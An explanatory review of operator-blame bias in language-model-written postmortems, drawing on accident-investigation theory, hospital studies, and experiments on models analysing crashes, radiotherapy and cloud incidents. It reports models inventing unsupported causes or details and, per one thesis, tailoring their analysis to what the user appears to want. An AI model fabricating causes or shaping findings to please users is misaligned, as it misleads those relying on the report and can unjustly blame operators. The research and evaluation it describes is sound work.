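# Blame attribution bias when language models write postmortems of failures

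## How investigators explain failures, and what counts as blame bias

A postmortem is a written analysis of a failure that covers what happened, why, and what should change. Software companies write postmortems after outages. Hospitals and transport agencies write similar documents after a patient is harmed or a vehicle crashes, but usually call them investigations. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter by Google engineers on how the company runs its large services, lists what Google's postmortems contain: the incident, its impact, the steps staff took to limit it, the root causes, and the follow-up work meant to prevent a recurrence.

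Language models, called analyst models in this role, now draft some postmortems from logs, messages and interview notes. One concern is that they may show operator-blame bias. The operator is the person or AI agent whose actions were closest to the failure, and an analyst has this bias if it names the operator as the cause more often, or more heavily, than the evidence supports. Critics accused human investigators of the same bias decades earlier, and most of the vocabulary and arguments come from that debate.

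### One outage, two explanations

On the morning of 28 February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was investigating a slow billing system. The engineer was authorised to do the work and followed an established playbook, running a command meant to remove a few servers from service. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended, including some that supported two essential parts of S3, the company's storage service. Both parts then needed a full restart. S3 took a little over four hours to return to normal in the affected region, and other Amazon services that relied on it also failed.

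Axios' *Amazon blames human error for Tuesday's massive AWS outage* (2017) gives the short explanation that an employee entered a command incorrectly and the service went down.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* reports the wrong input in a single sentence and gives far more space to the conditions around it. The tool "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly" and had no check to stop a removal that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity. Engineers had not fully restarted either subsystem in the larger regions for many years, during which S3 had grown enormously, so the restart took longer than expected. The public status page also depended on S3, so AWS could not update it for two hours.

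Both explanations are true, but they lead to different fixes. If the cause is the engineer's mistake, the obvious remedy is training or a reprimand, but the next engineer who makes the same typo will take the service down again. AWS instead slowed the tool down, added the missing check, began an audit of its other tools and brought forward a plan to split the index subsystem into smaller parts.

A contributing factor is any condition or action that made the failure possible, more likely or worse. The wrong input was one, the missing check was another, and the slow restart was a third because it lengthened the outage, though it did not start it. A systemic cause is a contributing factor in design, tools, procedures, staffing, incentives, management or regulation. Of the three factors, only the missing check and the slow restart were systemic. An account that left out the typing mistake would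 still be poor, because it would not explain why the outage began at 9:37 that morning. Systemic accounts also leave some causes unexplained. AWS did not explain why the tool had lacked a limit, or why the work of splitting the subsystem had waited. Every investigator has to stop at some point, and much of the argument about blame is about where they should stop.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

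"Who was to blame for the outage?" combines three questions: what caused it, who was responsible for it, and who deserves blame. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives separate formal definitions of cause, responsibility and blame, which are simple enough to apply to the S3 case.

Chockler and Halpern start from the counterfactual test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test fails when other causes would have produced the outcome anyway. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, so no vote counts as a cause. They therefore ask whether the outcome would depend on A under some contingency, which is a set of changes to other facts. If five voters had switched sides, the candidate would have won 6–5 and each of the six remaining votes would have been decisive, so every vote in the 11–0 win counts as a cause. Further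 conditions keep the definition from counting facts that played no part in the outcome.

A's degree of responsibility for B is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make B depend on A. In the 11–0 election, N is 5, so each winning voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 5–4 election, the outcome already depends on every winning vote, so N is 0 and each winning voter has a degree of 1.

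The S3 outage is like the close election. In the simplest model, it needed both a wrong input and a tool that would accept it, so the mistake and the missing check each have a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees do not have to add up to 1, so finding the tool responsible does not reduce the engineer's responsibility. People who write "70% operator error" assume that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided, usually without arguing for it.

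Blame depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the agent thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. By this definition, an engineer who thought a routine command had a one in a thousand chance of bringing down S3 would have a degree of blame of about 1/1000, even if they were fully responsible for causing the outage. Chockler and Halpern add that courts often care less about what people knew than about what they should have known. Whoever assigns blame has to choose one of these standards, and the choice can't be determined from the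 log files.

None of this is a moral judgment, because the definitions deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it. Philosophers draw a similar distinction in ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person clearly caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are blameworthy for it.

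The distinction between cause and blame applies to individual sentences in a draft postmortem. "The engineer's command removed the servers" is a correct causal claim. "The engineer failed to take proper care" assigns blame and needs different evidence. A reader who counts both as blaming the operator will overestimate how much the postmortem does so.

People's judgements about causes are known to depend on what they regard as normal or typical, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the definition of cause to take account of this. In an accident, the operator's slip is often unusual, while the missing safeguard was missing the day before as well. If people reserve the word "cause" for departures from routine, they will tend to name the operator as the cause even when they accept that the slip and the missing safeguard were both necessary.

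### Attribution error, hindsight and the blameless postmortem

Social psychologists have studied a related habit since the 1960s. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, describe it as inferring a person's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. In the classic 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave people essays for or against Fidel Castro and told some of them that a debate coach had assigned the writer's side. Those readers still inferred that the writer held the view in the essay, though much more weakly than readers who thought the writer had chosen freely. In 1977 Lee Ross gave the name "fundamental attribution error" to the underlying tendency to underestimate the power of situations. Someone writing a postmortem would make this error by writing "the engineer was careless" when the evidence supports only "the engineer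 made a mistake that the tool made easy".

Hindsight bias is a separate problem, which Wong and Pawlicki (2025) define in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* as the tendency to overestimate one's ability to have foreseen the incident. One of their cases, from a radiotherapy clinic, shows how it can affect an investigation. Partway through a breast-cancer treatment, the radiation therapists noticed that the patient's position differed from the expected one. They discussed it, checked that the board under the patient was correct, and carried on. Afterwards one of them saw that the positioning software had the wrong reference surface open. The software had loaded that surface by default. During the treatment, the displacement was below the threshold that required action, and the monitoring system, which would otherwise have switched off the beam, showed the patient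 within tolerance. Yet anyone who knows the outcome sees the difference in position as a warning that the staff failed to heed.

Following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, Dobbe (2022) writes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that an investigator with hindsight bias asks what the operator did wrong and neglects to ask what the logical thing to do was, given the circumstances. Dobbe also cites a lesson from Nancy Leveson, an engineer who founded much of the field of system safety, that operator error is a product of its environment, so reducing it means changing that environment.

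Software companies answered both problems with the blameless postmortem. Google says such a postmortem identifies the contributing causes without blaming any individual or team, and assumes that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. The reason is practical, since people who expect punishment keep quiet about mistakes and investigators then lose their best witnesses.

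A blameless postmortem may still identify who made a mistake, as the software company Atlassian states in *How to run a blameless postmortem*, though some people take "blameless" to mean that no one may be mentioned. In Atlassian's example, an engineer made a syntax error in a configuration file and took the whole company down for 45 minutes. The review traced the outage to that error, and the fix was an automatic check on the file before anything loads it. A draft that hides what individuals did is also flawed. Critics doubt that people can suspend blame, and they worry about accountability. The evidence in favor of the practice is thin, since Google and Atlassian both report that it works for them but neither offers a comparison with teams that don't use it.

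### Accident models and the frameworks built on them

Investigators also start with assumptions about how accidents happen, and Wong and Pawlicki argue that these assumptions shape both the investigation and its findings. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich described an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, one of which was "fault of the person". Investigators who think of accidents this way will look for a person at fault.

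James Reason's Swiss cheese model, from 1990, moved attention away from frontline staff. It represents an organisation's safety barriers, from management decisions to a worker's checklist, as slices of cheese. Every slice has holes that open, close and shift, and an accident happens when holes line up through all the slices. Reason called the holes nearest the accident active failures, which include mistakes by frontline staff. He called those further back latent conditions, such as poor equipment design, short staffing or gaps in training. Latent conditions deserve more of the repair effort because a single one can cause many different mistakes. A flaw in a clinic's training programme may lead to a badly positioned patient one week and a wrongly outlined organ another week.

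In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticize the model for treating failures as random, when risk depends on how the system is put together. They stress that accidents can happen even when no component fails. The S3 tool, for example, did not fail, since it carried out the input it was given. Adding slices may not help much. Wong and Pawlicki give the example of a clinic that adds a second physicist to check every treatment plan. If the clinic is overloaded, both physicists work under the same time pressure and can miss the same item.

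Three frameworks turn such pictures into procedures:

- **HFACS**, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, grew out of Reason's model and the study of aviation accidents. The investigator sorts findings into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences.
- **AcciMap** comes from the work of the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. The investigator draws a chart whose levels run from equipment and individual staff up through management and regulators to government, puts each contributing factor on its level, and joins causes to effects with arrows.
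- **STAMP** is Leveson's accident model, and **CAST** is the method for applying it to an accident that has happened. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control: someone or something that should have kept the system safe lacked the right goal, the power to act, an accurate picture of the system, or feedback about its state. The investigator maps who controls whom and asks, at each level, why the decisions there made sense at the time.

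### What human investigators find

An analyst model that faults people in half its findings may be no worse than human investigators. The most useful figures for comparison come from healthcare.

Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 investigations of the most serious class of incident, from 56 health services in three Australian states. They selected 100 reports per state, at random within each type of incident and investigation. In almost every report, the investigators said they had taken a systems approach. The reports named 923 contributing factors. Because one factor could involve several levels of the system, the researchers made 1,458 classifications, of which 677 (47%) were at the level of the person. Another 23% were at the level of tools and technology, 19% at the level of the organisation,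 and about 2% each at the levels of the physical surroundings and the world outside the health service. In 32 investigations (11%), every factor was at the person level.

The 47% classified as "Person" includes communication within the care team, which can be as much a matter of organisation as of individuals, and even the patient's clinical condition, so it is not the share of blame that fell on clinicians. Factors concerning individual staff, such as their decisions, made up 17% of all classifications. The coding also involved judgement. One researcher classified each report, and the group used a shared codebook and weekly discussions to stay consistent. The published agreement scores are for the type of incident, not the factors.

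The finding about single-level reports is harder to dismiss, as is the small number of contributing factors in many reports. The median report named two, and 23% named none. Bowditch and colleagues contrast this with recent research on aviation incidents, in which analyses by human-factors experts often found 15 or 16. They suggest the gap exists partly because investigators rely on staff interviews and documents, where individual actions are easiest to see, and partly because many investigators are clinicians with little training in safety science.

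Recommendations also focus more on people's behaviour than on the system. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, pooled 11 studies of hospital investigations in several countries and extracted 4,579 recommendations. They graded them on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, on which a strong recommendation changes the system (by redesigning equipment or simplifying a process, for example) and a weak one asks people to behave differently. Of the 3,262 that fitted the scale, 6.8% were strong and 65% weak. Training accounted for more than a quarter of all the recommendations. Bowditch and colleagues found a similar share of strong recommendations, 6%, in their Australian sample. However, Lea and colleagues note that hospitals use such hierarchies with minimal empirical evidence that the "strong" measures work better.

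### When a high share of operator blame is a bias

None of these percentages proves bias, because some failures are caused mainly by what the operator did, and a set of reports could contain many of them. Calling 47% too high requires some idea of the correct figure, and the hospital studies had no independent account of the causes to compare with the reports.

Psychologists studying attribution ran into the same difficulty. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that the readers of the Castro essays may have made no error. Calling their judgment an error assumes that an instruction fully determines what a writer does, so that an assigned essay carries no information about the writer's opinions. But in a 1980 experiment, fewer than 70% of students complied when told to write in favour of a controversial school policy. If people who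 disagree are more likely to refuse, a completed essay is some evidence that its writer agrees, and a reader is right to shift slightly towards that conclusion. Walker and colleagues conclude that readers should be compared with an unbiased observer who has the same information.

How much an error reveals about the person who made it depends on how often others would have made it in the same situation, which postmortems rarely record. Suppose one engineer in ten is careless, and that careless engineers mistype a certain command 6% of the time and careful ones 2%. After an engineer mistypes it, the probability that the engineer is careless rises from 10% to 25%. An analyst who stays at 10% ignores evidence, and one who writes that the engineer was probably careless greatly overstates it. If the tool were so confusing that 97% of careless engineers and 90% of careful ones would make the mistake,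 the same slip would raise the probability only to about 11%.

People can also make the opposite error. Walker and colleagues cite a 1982 study by George Quattrone in which people who knew about someone's disposition gave too much weight to the situation, at least by the usual standard. An analyst can likewise be too lenient toward the operator, and a test that measures only excess blame won't detect this.

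So a claim of bias needs a reference to compare against, and there are broadly three kinds. The cleanest is a known cause. If testers plant a fault in a system, or can rerun a failed episode with one suspected cause changed, they can check the analyst's answer against what made the difference. This is rarely possible for hospital deaths or plane crashes. Even a planted fault may cause a failure only in combination with other conditions, and then more than one answer is correct.

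An expert analysis is the usual substitute, and a good one can greatly change the explanation of a failure. After a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, the company's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers but, as Dobbe recounts, also found that the design of the automation let the driver rely on it too much and disengage for long periods. But experts vary. Scoring an analyst model against the 300 Australian hospital reports would reward it for agreeing with investigators who often looked no further than the staff.

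Testers can also check for blame bias without knowing the right answer. They give the analyst two versions of the same facts that differ only in something that should not matter, such as whether the operator is described as a person or as an AI agent, and compare the results. If the blame shifts consistently with the wording, the evidence cannot be the reason. This test is easy to run and works on real cases, but it detects only inconsistency. It does not show which answer is closer to the truth, and an analyst that blames the operator too much will pass if it does so equally in both versions.

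## Do language models blame operators? Evidence from accidents involving people

The most direct test of operator-blame bias in language models is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* (Oguz, 2025). Oguz gave two models short descriptions of car crashes. The models mostly recommended changes to the system around the driver when asked how to prevent such crashes, but named the driver in about two thirds of cases when asked who was most responsible. The strength of this evidence for bias depends on the details of the experiment.

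### One crash, three questions

Each description was two sentences long and read like a news item. In one, a 24-year-old man died in Stockholm after his car hit a tree, and police reported that he had been checking his phone when he lost control on a curve. Oguz varied six details:

- what the driver did (used a phone, drove 30 km/h over the limit, or drove after 16 hours awake)
- whether the driver died or suffered a spinal cord injury
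- the driver's age
- the driver's gender
- whether the country had few or many road deaths
- whether the trip was private or a food delivery

The combinations make 144 scenarios, and in April 2025 Oguz ran each one once on OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and once on DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, collecting 288 sets of answers. The driver is the only person the description mentions, so the "victim" in the thesis's title is also the operator.

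Oguz asked the model three questions about every crash, always in the same order. For the prevention question, the model had to imagine being a road safety expert and say how to prevent similar incidents, "and by whom". For the responsibility question, it had to say who was "the most responsible". For the rating question, it had to give scores from 1 to 5 for six levels based on the AcciMap framework: government, regulators, company management, technical management, the actions of the people involved, and equipment and surroundings.

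The prevention answers contained 2,561 suggestions, about nine per answer. Only 270 (10.5%) were for drivers to carry out, and Oguz classed the other 89.5% as systemic. Of these, 804 were for governments and regulators, 632 for employers, 292 for technology companies and 236 for road authorities. The rest were for smaller groups such as charities, families and insurers.

The responsibility question produced a different pattern. Both models named the driver every time on private trips, but they named the delivery company in 100 of 144 cases on work trips, where the choice depended heavily on what the driver had done.

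| What the driver did | Private trips: driver named | Work trips: driver named | Work trips: company named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove while fatigued | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Drove too fast | 48 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Was distracted | 48 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

An answer that Oguz coded as "driver" could still spread responsibility widely. For the Stockholm crash, DeepSeek wrote that responsibility was shared, with the driver primarily accountable, then listed possible failings by phone makers, road authorities, police and car makers. It rated the driver 5, the roadside and the curve 4, and the government and vehicle technology 3.

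### What the road-accident results can support

Oguz concludes that the models do not show traditional victim blaming, but have the subtler fault of changing their method of analysis to match what the user seems to want. The answers did change with the question, but the experiment does not fully support this conclusion.

The 89.5% figure is less striking when compared with an even spread of suggestions. Five of the six levels count as systemic, so an even spread over the levels would be 83% systemic. Oguz also sorted the suggestions by who should act, and drivers were only one of the eleven groups, so an even spread over the groups would be 91% systemic, slightly above the models' figure. An even spread isn't the right baseline, but it shows how much of the figure comes from the choice of categories. The words "and by whom" also prompted the models to list parties, and Oguz counted a suggestion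 once for each party it named.

Another problem is that the coding records who should act rather than what should change. An awareness campaign counts as systemic because a government or a charity runs it, even though it aims to change how drivers behave. Awareness campaigns, traffic enforcement and driver training made up at least 743 of the suggestions. These and the 270 suggestions for drivers themselves were all attempts to change drivers' behaviour, and together they made up about 40% of the total. Hospital investigators also rely heavily on training.

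The prevention and responsibility answers are also compatible. An experienced investigator could recommend guardrails and phone-blocking software and still hold the driver who was looking at a phone most responsible. The responsibility question also allows only one name as an answer. For the S3 outage, that would have hidden either the engineer's mistake or the missing check, though both were necessary for the outage. Oguz did not run the test needed to show that models tell users what they want to hear, which would keep the question fixed and change only what the user appeared to believe.

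The difference between private and work trips can also be explained without bias. A private trip has no employer to blame, so the only alternatives to the driver are more distant bodies such as the road authority. The work scenarios also included evidence about the employer, beyond the word "delivery". In one, the driver was speeding to complete a delivery on time, and in another the driver fell asleep after working for 16 hours straight. A good analyst should take those facts into account, so some of the shift in blame from driver to company, which Oguz calls "context-driven scapegoating", may be sound reasoning.

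Some of it may also be too lenient towards the driver. The fatigue scenario leaves out who set the hours, yet both models named the company in all 48 cases. A careful investigator would first find out why the driver worked such a long shift. A model writing a postmortem would make the same mistake if it reported pressure from management that the record does not document.

When a delivery driver crashed while distracted, DeepSeek named the company in 9 of 12 fatal crashes but only 1 of 12 non-fatal ones. (Oguz's discussion gives 25% for the non-fatal crashes, but only 1 in 12 fits the overall total of 100.) The driver had done the same thing in both sets, so the outcome should not have changed the answer. ChatGPT named the driver in 23 of its 24 distraction cases, whatever the outcome. The DeepSeek result rests on 24 answers, and Oguz found it by searching all the variables for the ones that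 best separated the answers, so it could be partly chance. If it is real, it is the opposite of what Walster found in a 1966 experiment that Oguz cites, in which human observers held the individual more responsible as the consequences of an accident became worse.

Other details made little difference. Attributions differed by about 3 percentage points between men and women and by less than 1 point between safer and more dangerous countries. Oguz welcomes the small gender gap but objects to the small country gap, because an expert would expect different roads and law enforcement in Stockholm and Nairobi. This is a fair point about expertise, though only the city's name indicated the country.

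Oguz also reports that in all 288 cases the model gave the highest score to whoever it had named as responsible. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because Oguz opened a new conversation for each scenario but asked all three questions within it. The model could therefore read its earlier answer while choosing its ratings, and Oguz acknowledges that this created pressure to confirm that answer. In three cases two levels tied for the top score, and Oguz's rule settled ties in favour of the individual level. The shared conversation may also have affected the responsibility answers, because the model had just written a long list of systemic measures. Without that list, it might have named the driver more often.

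The largest gap is that no safety expert analysed the same crashes, so it is impossible to say whether naming the driver in every private trip is excessive. The two-sentence descriptions also left little to analyse. DeepSeek, for example, could say only that the road authority shared responsibility if the curve was badly designed. A real postmortem starts from logs, messages and interviews that could show whether it was.

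Finally, Oguz never asked the models to explain what happened and why, as a postmortem would. Oguz writes that models fail to apply systems thinking unless someone prompts them to, but the experiment included no neutral request for an analysis. Oguz does cite some older evidence for the claim, a 2023 study in which Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues asked ChatGPT safety questions from nine areas and found that it tended to stress individual behaviour. The thesis supports a modest recommendation for people commissioning postmortems, which is to ask for the contributing factors rather than the person most responsible. A request for the person most responsible will usually produce a name, even from a model that can list many other factors.

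### Radiotherapy incidents and the experts' causes

Some hospital incidents come with an expert analysis that can serve as a reference, which Oguz's scenarios lacked. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026) used 19 published cases from a US system through which radiotherapy clinics share errors and near misses. Each case contains a narrative of the incident, followed by causes and lessons from a national expert panel. The researchers gave four models only the narrative and asked for a root cause analysis. Their prompt followed a professional association's outline: put the events in order, ask "why" three times, identify the conditions that led to the incident, and write causal statements.

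Five medical physicists then judged the results, two for each case, without knowing which model had written which analysis.

| Model | Share of experts' causes found | Share of model's causes that matched the experts' | Share of model's causes judged correct | Analyses with invented or unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 70% | 92% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 70% | 88% | 32% |
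| Grok 3 | 72% | 61% | 82% | 29% |
| o3 | 69% | 66% | 77% | 61% |

The physicists accepted many causes that the experts' reports did not contain. For Gemini, 70% of the causes matched the report, but the physicists judged 92% correct, so about a fifth were reasonable additions. A test that scored only agreement with the report would have counted those as errors. The first column may overstate the models' performance, because the researchers counted every model statement that matched an expert's cause, so two statements about the same cause could both count. The differences between models in the first two columns were not statistically significant.

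These scores do not measure blame, because they do not separate individual causes from system causes. Both "the therapist did not check the reference image" and "the checklist did not include the reference image" might match an expert's point about the missing check. The scores also do not show which kind of cause the experts favored. Counting each kind in the models' analyses and the experts' reports would show whether the models favor individual causes more than the experts do. Another team could do this, because the 19 cases are public.

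On a single case, the researchers compared their structured prompt with a bare request for a root cause analysis. With the bare request, the model already identified broad systemic failures. With the structured prompt, it identified more specific ones, such as a gap in training about how the small bowel can move, and distinguished more clearly between root causes and the conditions that enabled them. This suggests that models do not always immediately blame the individual when asked for root causes, but one case can't show how often they do.

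The details the models invented were mostly explanations that the narrative did not justify, and the researchers considered them generally minor. In a postmortem, however, even a small invention such as "the staff were rushing" can become an accusation. One of the narratives described no failure, only a routine alert during daily imaging. One model failed to produce an analysis of it, and the other three supplied causes anyway. The model without an analysis failed completely on the study's measures, although Wang and colleagues thought it had read the situation correctly.

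The models would probably do worse on ordinary incident reports. Experts had selected and edited these cases for teaching, so the narratives were cleaner and may have hinted at the causes. The models may also have seen the published reports during training. Pairs of physicists rating quality on a five-point scale gave the same score only about half the time, though their scores were usually within one point of each other.

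Sorting the causes into categories is not always enough to measure the balance of blame, because one category can cover both systemic causes and operator error. In a related project, *Quantitative Risk Assessment in Radiation Oncology via LLM-Powered Root Cause Analysis*, Wang, Najad-Davarani and colleagues (2025) had a model assign contributory factors to 254 incidents at their own institution. Treatment planning and "procedural" factors often appeared together, in 152 incidents. A procedural factor could mean that the procedure was poor, which is a systemic cause, or that somebody didn't follow a good one, which points to the operator.

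### Laboratory tests of attribution

Psychological tests isolate attribution by using very short stories and fixed answers. They are easier to interpret than a full analysis but much less like a postmortem.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), an early large study, tested 20 models for 30 biases. Its test of the fundamental attribution error compares how a model explains a controversial action when it is cast as the person acting and when it is cast as an observer. In each case, the model chooses on a seven-point scale between an explanation based on character and one based on circumstances. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and its sign shows the direction of the bias. A positive score means that the model explains its own action by circumstances and the same action in others by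 character.

GPT-4o averaged 0.18. A move from 5 to 6 on the seven-point scale gives about 0.17, so the typical effect was roughly one point. For comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.60 on the test of anchoring, which is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate.

This score is a poor measure of how harshly a model treats an operator. It measures only the difference between the roles, so a model that blamed character heavily in both would score 0. A model investigating people is always an observer, so the comparison is more relevant when a model examines its own failure.

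In the same survey, Malberg and colleagues also tested for hindsight bias, which is closer to an investigator's work. They asked each model to judge an estimate of a quantity made by independent evaluators. In one version, they also told the model the true value, which the evaluators had not known. All 20 models moved towards the true value, with average scores between 0.12 and 0.53. When analysing an accident, a model with this bias could overstate what the operator should have foreseen. However, the models in this test judged estimates of quantities, not whether anyone was at fault.

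A later study looked at explanations of success and failure. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, wrote 400 templates for short statements, such as one about a student failing a programming class, and turned them into about 140,000 prompts. For each failure, the model chose between low effort, low ability, a difficult task and bad luck. Effort and ability are internal causes, while difficulty and luck are external. The researchers measured the balance as

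d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck),

where each p is the probability the model gave to that option. If a model gives 0.3 to low effort, 0.1 to low ability, 0.4 to difficulty and 0.2 to luck, d is −0.2, a slight lean towards external causes.

When only one person appeared in the story, the three models tended to attribute failures to external causes, the opposite of operator-blame bias. All three shifted towards internal causes when the story included a second person who had failed at the same task. Model size also seemed to matter. The smallest model (8 billion parameters) favoured external causes, while the two larger ones (32 and 70 billion) put more weight on effort and ability. The leniency in the single-person stories may therefore not hold for the much larger models that companies use for serious work.

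Raj and colleagues, who signalled identity mainly through names, also found differences by gender, nationality, race and religion. Oguz found almost no gender difference, but the two results are compatible. Oguz analysed the models' written answers, such as the party they named and their ratings from 1 to 5. Raj and colleagues used probabilities, which can reveal a bias too small to change a written answer. The two studies also used different models and different kinds of failure.

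None of the four options mentions a tool, a procedure or a manager, which limits what we can conclude about postmortems from the results. Bad luck and a badly designed tool are both external to the operator, but only the tool can be repaired. A model could strongly favour external causes and still miss every systemic one. The effect of adding a second person is more useful, because most real incidents involve several people. It suggests that a model may judge the same mistake differently depending on who else appears in the record, even when the added person's presence does not help explain the cause.

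### Software postmortems remain untested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether models blame people too much in software postmortems. Research on software incidents evaluates whether models can find the technical cause.

Language models often don't blame operators. According to *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on reports of cloud incidents, models often leave out critical technical details, give generic causes or invent plausible ones. In one incident, file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes traffic between servers. A model correctly named file upload as the affected function but attributed the failure to a "backend service, API, or database" problem.

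A reviewer checking for operator blame would find nothing wrong with that sentence, because it mentions no person. But it omits the change that started the incident, so no reader would ask who or what made the change, which checks it passed, and why those checks didn't stop it. A vague explanation can look blameless and systemic without being accurate or useful.

Automatic scoring can hide this kind of error. Descriptions of root causes often take the form "A due to B", where A is the visible consequence and B is the cause. Models tend to repeat A, which is already in the incident summary, and miss B. Measures based on shared words still give them credit for A. The radiotherapy study used a more sophisticated measure that compares meaning, and the models' full texts scored between 0.79 and 0.83 out of 1. However, the study warns that such scores may not capture whether a causal link is correct.

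Another common error is confusing the component that shows the symptom with the one that caused it. *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* catalogues mistakes made by models investigating cloud failures, and this one occurred consistently across models and ways of organising the work. Operators are often in a similar position, because their action is the last visible event before the failure. A model that blames the component with the symptom might also blame the operator, but this is only an analogy until someone tests it.

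### Where a bias might come from

The usual explanation for operator-blame bias in models is their training text. People often blame individuals for accidents, and a model trained on news reports and investigations could learn to do the same. Oguz raises this as a reason for concern. Malberg and colleagues make a similar argument about cognitive biases in general, and add that developers may introduce human biases when they tune models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Neither study tested these ideas. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on texts that assign blame differently and compare their analyses of the same incidents.

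Oguz infers from the similarity between ChatGPT and DeepSeek that the pattern comes from how current language models are built, not from one company's training. But two models are a small sample, and there are simpler explanations. The two may agree because they learned from similar texts, or because the question was easy and both answered it sensibly. Oguz also suggests that DeepSeek treats fatal crashes differently because safety research has long focused on deaths, which is also untested.

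There is better evidence that the wording of a question matters. In the survey by Malberg and colleagues, models rated the same fact differently depending on whether it was stated positively or negatively, for example as a success rate or as the matching failure rate. The average score for this framing effect was 0.41. That test changed only the wording, whereas Oguz's questions differed in meaning and always came in the same order. Neither study compared neutral and accusing requests for a postmortem, such as "What caused the outage?" and "What did the engineer do wrong?" That comparison would be simple to run, and people who commission postmortems would learn more from it than from either study.

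The facts in the record are the other influence on blame with experimental support. In Oguz's scenarios, changing a private trip to a delivery moved the main responsibility from the driver to the company in 100 of 144 cases, and no other detail had a comparable effect. But the delivery scenarios added both an employer and other facts, such as a deadline or a 16-hour shift, so the experiment can't show whether the models responded to the presence of a company alone or to the evidence about how the driver was working.

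## Preparing the record the model will read

A model writing a postmortem can blame only the causes it finds in the record or guesses. The person commissioning the postmortem may have little say over the model, but does decide what it reads. The record can bias the model's attribution of blame if it omits the conditions the operator worked under or already contains someone's verdict.

### What logs leave out

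Logs usually record a command, the time it ran and the account that ran it. They seldom include why a tool had no limit, how many people were on shift or what deadline they were working to. A log of the S3 outage would show the engineer's command but not that the tool lacked a capacity check, because a missing check produces no log entry.

A postmortem published by Anthropic shows how much of the relevant evidence can be missing from the logs. A bug had made its coding tool, Claude Code, forgetful and repetitive. The faulty change had passed unit tests and several human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce. A change history would have identified the change and probably its author. To learn why nobody caught it, an investigator would also need the review records, the test results and a list of the experiments running at the time.

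Models often name a cause even when the record has too little information to show one. *CloudIR-Bench* contains 950 incident reports from five cloud services. It removes the sentences that reveal the cause, gives models a title and short summary of each incident, and asks for the root cause. In a manual check of 375 answers from three models, only 99 (26.4%) were correct, and seven of those were precise.

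The low score is weak evidence about how models handle a full record, because a human expert might not have done much better with so little to read. The 276 wrong answers are more informative. The model held back for lack of evidence in only 16 of them, while 84 contained invented facts and 73 contained faulty reasoning. Asking for a prediction discouraged holding back, but asking for a postmortem does too.

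The root-cause section of a finished report can also leave out important causes. On 27 April 2022, Gmail delayed some customers' email for about an hour. Google's root-cause text attributes the delay to a configuration change made by engineers. Google's plan to release future changes in stages instead of globally appears only in the list of long-term fixes. The global release was arguably a systemic cause, but a model that read only the root-cause text would not learn about it. In *CloudIR-Bench*, 911 reports give a root cause and 555 give long-term fixes, so the fixes are often available and worth including. *CloudIR-Bench* also acknowledges that engineers write these reports under limits on what they can disclose, so some causes may be missing entirely.

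### Verdicts already in the record

It can be hard to tell whether a model added blame or copied it from the accident reports it was given. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causation analysis of crane-related accident reports by utilizing ChatGPT and complex networks*, had ChatGPT extract causal factors from reports of 95 crane accidents in Hong Kong between 2011 and 2020. They analysed how the factors were connected and identified ten critical ones. Two of these, "carelessness" and "operation error", are about what people did. The other eight are physical conditions or events, such as an unbalanced crane, a mechanical failure, a dropped load or a worker's fall.

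None of the ten is about training, supervision, staffing or schedules, and events such as a dropped load themselves need to be explained. "Operation error" can simply state a cause, but calling something "carelessness" passes judgement on a person.

The list doesn't show whether an inspector or ChatGPT made that judgement. If an inspector wrote that a worker was careless, ChatGPT did what the researchers asked, and any bias was the inspector's. If the report said only that a worker was standing under a load, ChatGPT added the blame by summarising this as carelessness. The researchers surveyed experts about the quality of the extraction, but even a perfect extraction could repeat an inspector's mistaken judgement. A more useful check would be to look for a matching phrase in the report of every accident that ChatGPT labelled with "carelessness".

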